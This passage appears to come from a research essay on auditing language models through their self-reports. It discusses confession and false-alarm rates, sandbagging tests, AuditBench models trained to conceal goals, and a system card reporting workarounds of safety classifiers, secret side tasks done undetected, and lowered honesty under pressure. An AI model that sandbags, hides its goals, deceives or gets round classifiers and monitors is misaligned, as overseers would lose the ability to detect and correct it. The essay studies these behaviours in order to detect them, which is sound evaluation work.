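A confession to something specific can be much stronger evidence. In the distillation experiment, a judge given the 14 implanted behaviours checked the answers of the control student, which had none of them. Under the most insistent prompt, the control's answers matched each of 12 behaviours at most 1.5% of the time. Students of the models that had the behaviours confessed to them 65% of the time on average. With rates of 65% and 1.5%, a confession would raise the probability that a model has the behaviour from 1% to about 30%. But the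 judge was checking for a particular behaviour, so an auditor gets this benefit only if she has decided in advance what to look for and knows how often models without the behaviour claim to have it.

### Designing a better evaluation

An evaluation should measure how strong a goal is as well as whether the model says it has one. The auditor can describe a kind of situation, ask the model how often it would act on the goal in that situation, and compare the answer with how often it does. Researchers can also measure a goal's strength by scaling an adapter, or by changing what the model believes about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3.

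Evaluators should report results for borderline cases separately. Suppose a model's self-reports are right in 99% of clear cases and 60% of borderline ones. If a tenth of the test cases are borderline, the overall score is about 95%. A developer who has trained down a model's unwanted goal until tests barely detect it might rely on the 95% figure, when the relevant one is 60%. Separate scores also help explain the errors, since frequent mistakes in clear cases suggest a cause other than the difficulty of borderline cases.

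Every test also has to be run on models without the trait, to measure its false-alarm rate. If that rate had been 1% instead of 15.8% in the sandbagging example, a yes would have raised the chance of sandbagging from 1% to 25%. If 20 models without the trait all answered correctly, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%. About 300 would have to answer without a false alarm to give 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. These models should resemble the suspect one in size and training, because Llama and Gemma differ so much in how readily they confess.

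Some controls need no extra models. Cooney and colleagues asked the model organisms that secretly assume a user's gender whether they also knew the user's age or hair colour. A model that answers yes to everything fails this check. An auditor can also ask a model about AI assistants in general, as Blandfort and Pawar did, and check whether its answers about itself differ.

Finally, an evaluation needs evidence that does not depend on the model's description of itself. One group of AuditBench models is sceptical of AI regulation. The investigating agent identified this in one of 16 attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in eight when it could also see which concepts were active inside the network. For the models that give Anthropic researchers nothing but praise, having the model write the user's side of a conversation helped most. It invented users who said they worked at Anthropic,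 so the agent knew what to test.

These methods also have limits. On AuditBench models with the stronger concealment training, the agent did slightly worse on average with tools that read or altered activations than with chat alone. Atkinson and colleagues' method for recognising models that report accurately isn't yet reliable enough to use on a single model.

Self-reports are most useful in combination with such evidence. Suppose a behavioural test flags 40% of sandbagging models and 2% of others. A positive result raises the probability that a model is sandbagging from 1% to about 17%. If the model also reports sandbagging with the introspection adapter attached, the probability rises to about 30%, assuming the two results are independent. They might not be if, for instance, the same training made models that don't sandbag both perform erratically and readily report sandbagging.

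### How a developer uses these answers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, bases its conclusions about the model's goals on evidence other than the model's own account. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of the model and found that it worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of outputs. Anthropic judged that in these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. The assessment also includes automated tests of behaviour, a review of training data and analyses of the model's internal activity.

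Interviews with the model appear mainly in a separate chapter on its welfare. The model described its circumstances in mildly positive terms, and its ratings were highly consistent across interviews. Consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, since the poor predictions Blandfort and Pawar collected were consistent too. The model most often expressed concern about the validity of its self-reports, and it often noted that it might answer positively only because of its training. This concern is reasonable, but training could have produced it too, so it doesn't show that the model has examined its reports and found them unreliable.

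In the earlier system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also combined self-reports about welfare with evidence from probes that look for signs of emotion inside the network. The card also covers measurements of whether the model was aware of being tested without saying so.

Evidence from monitoring also has weaknesses. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The model was also less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to say something it knew was false when it judged the harm to be low.

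Anthropic trains its models to follow a written constitution. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to generally put safety first when Claude's aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic says this is because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. A model with flawed values could sincerely report good ones, so its confidence in its values would be a poor reason to relax that oversight.
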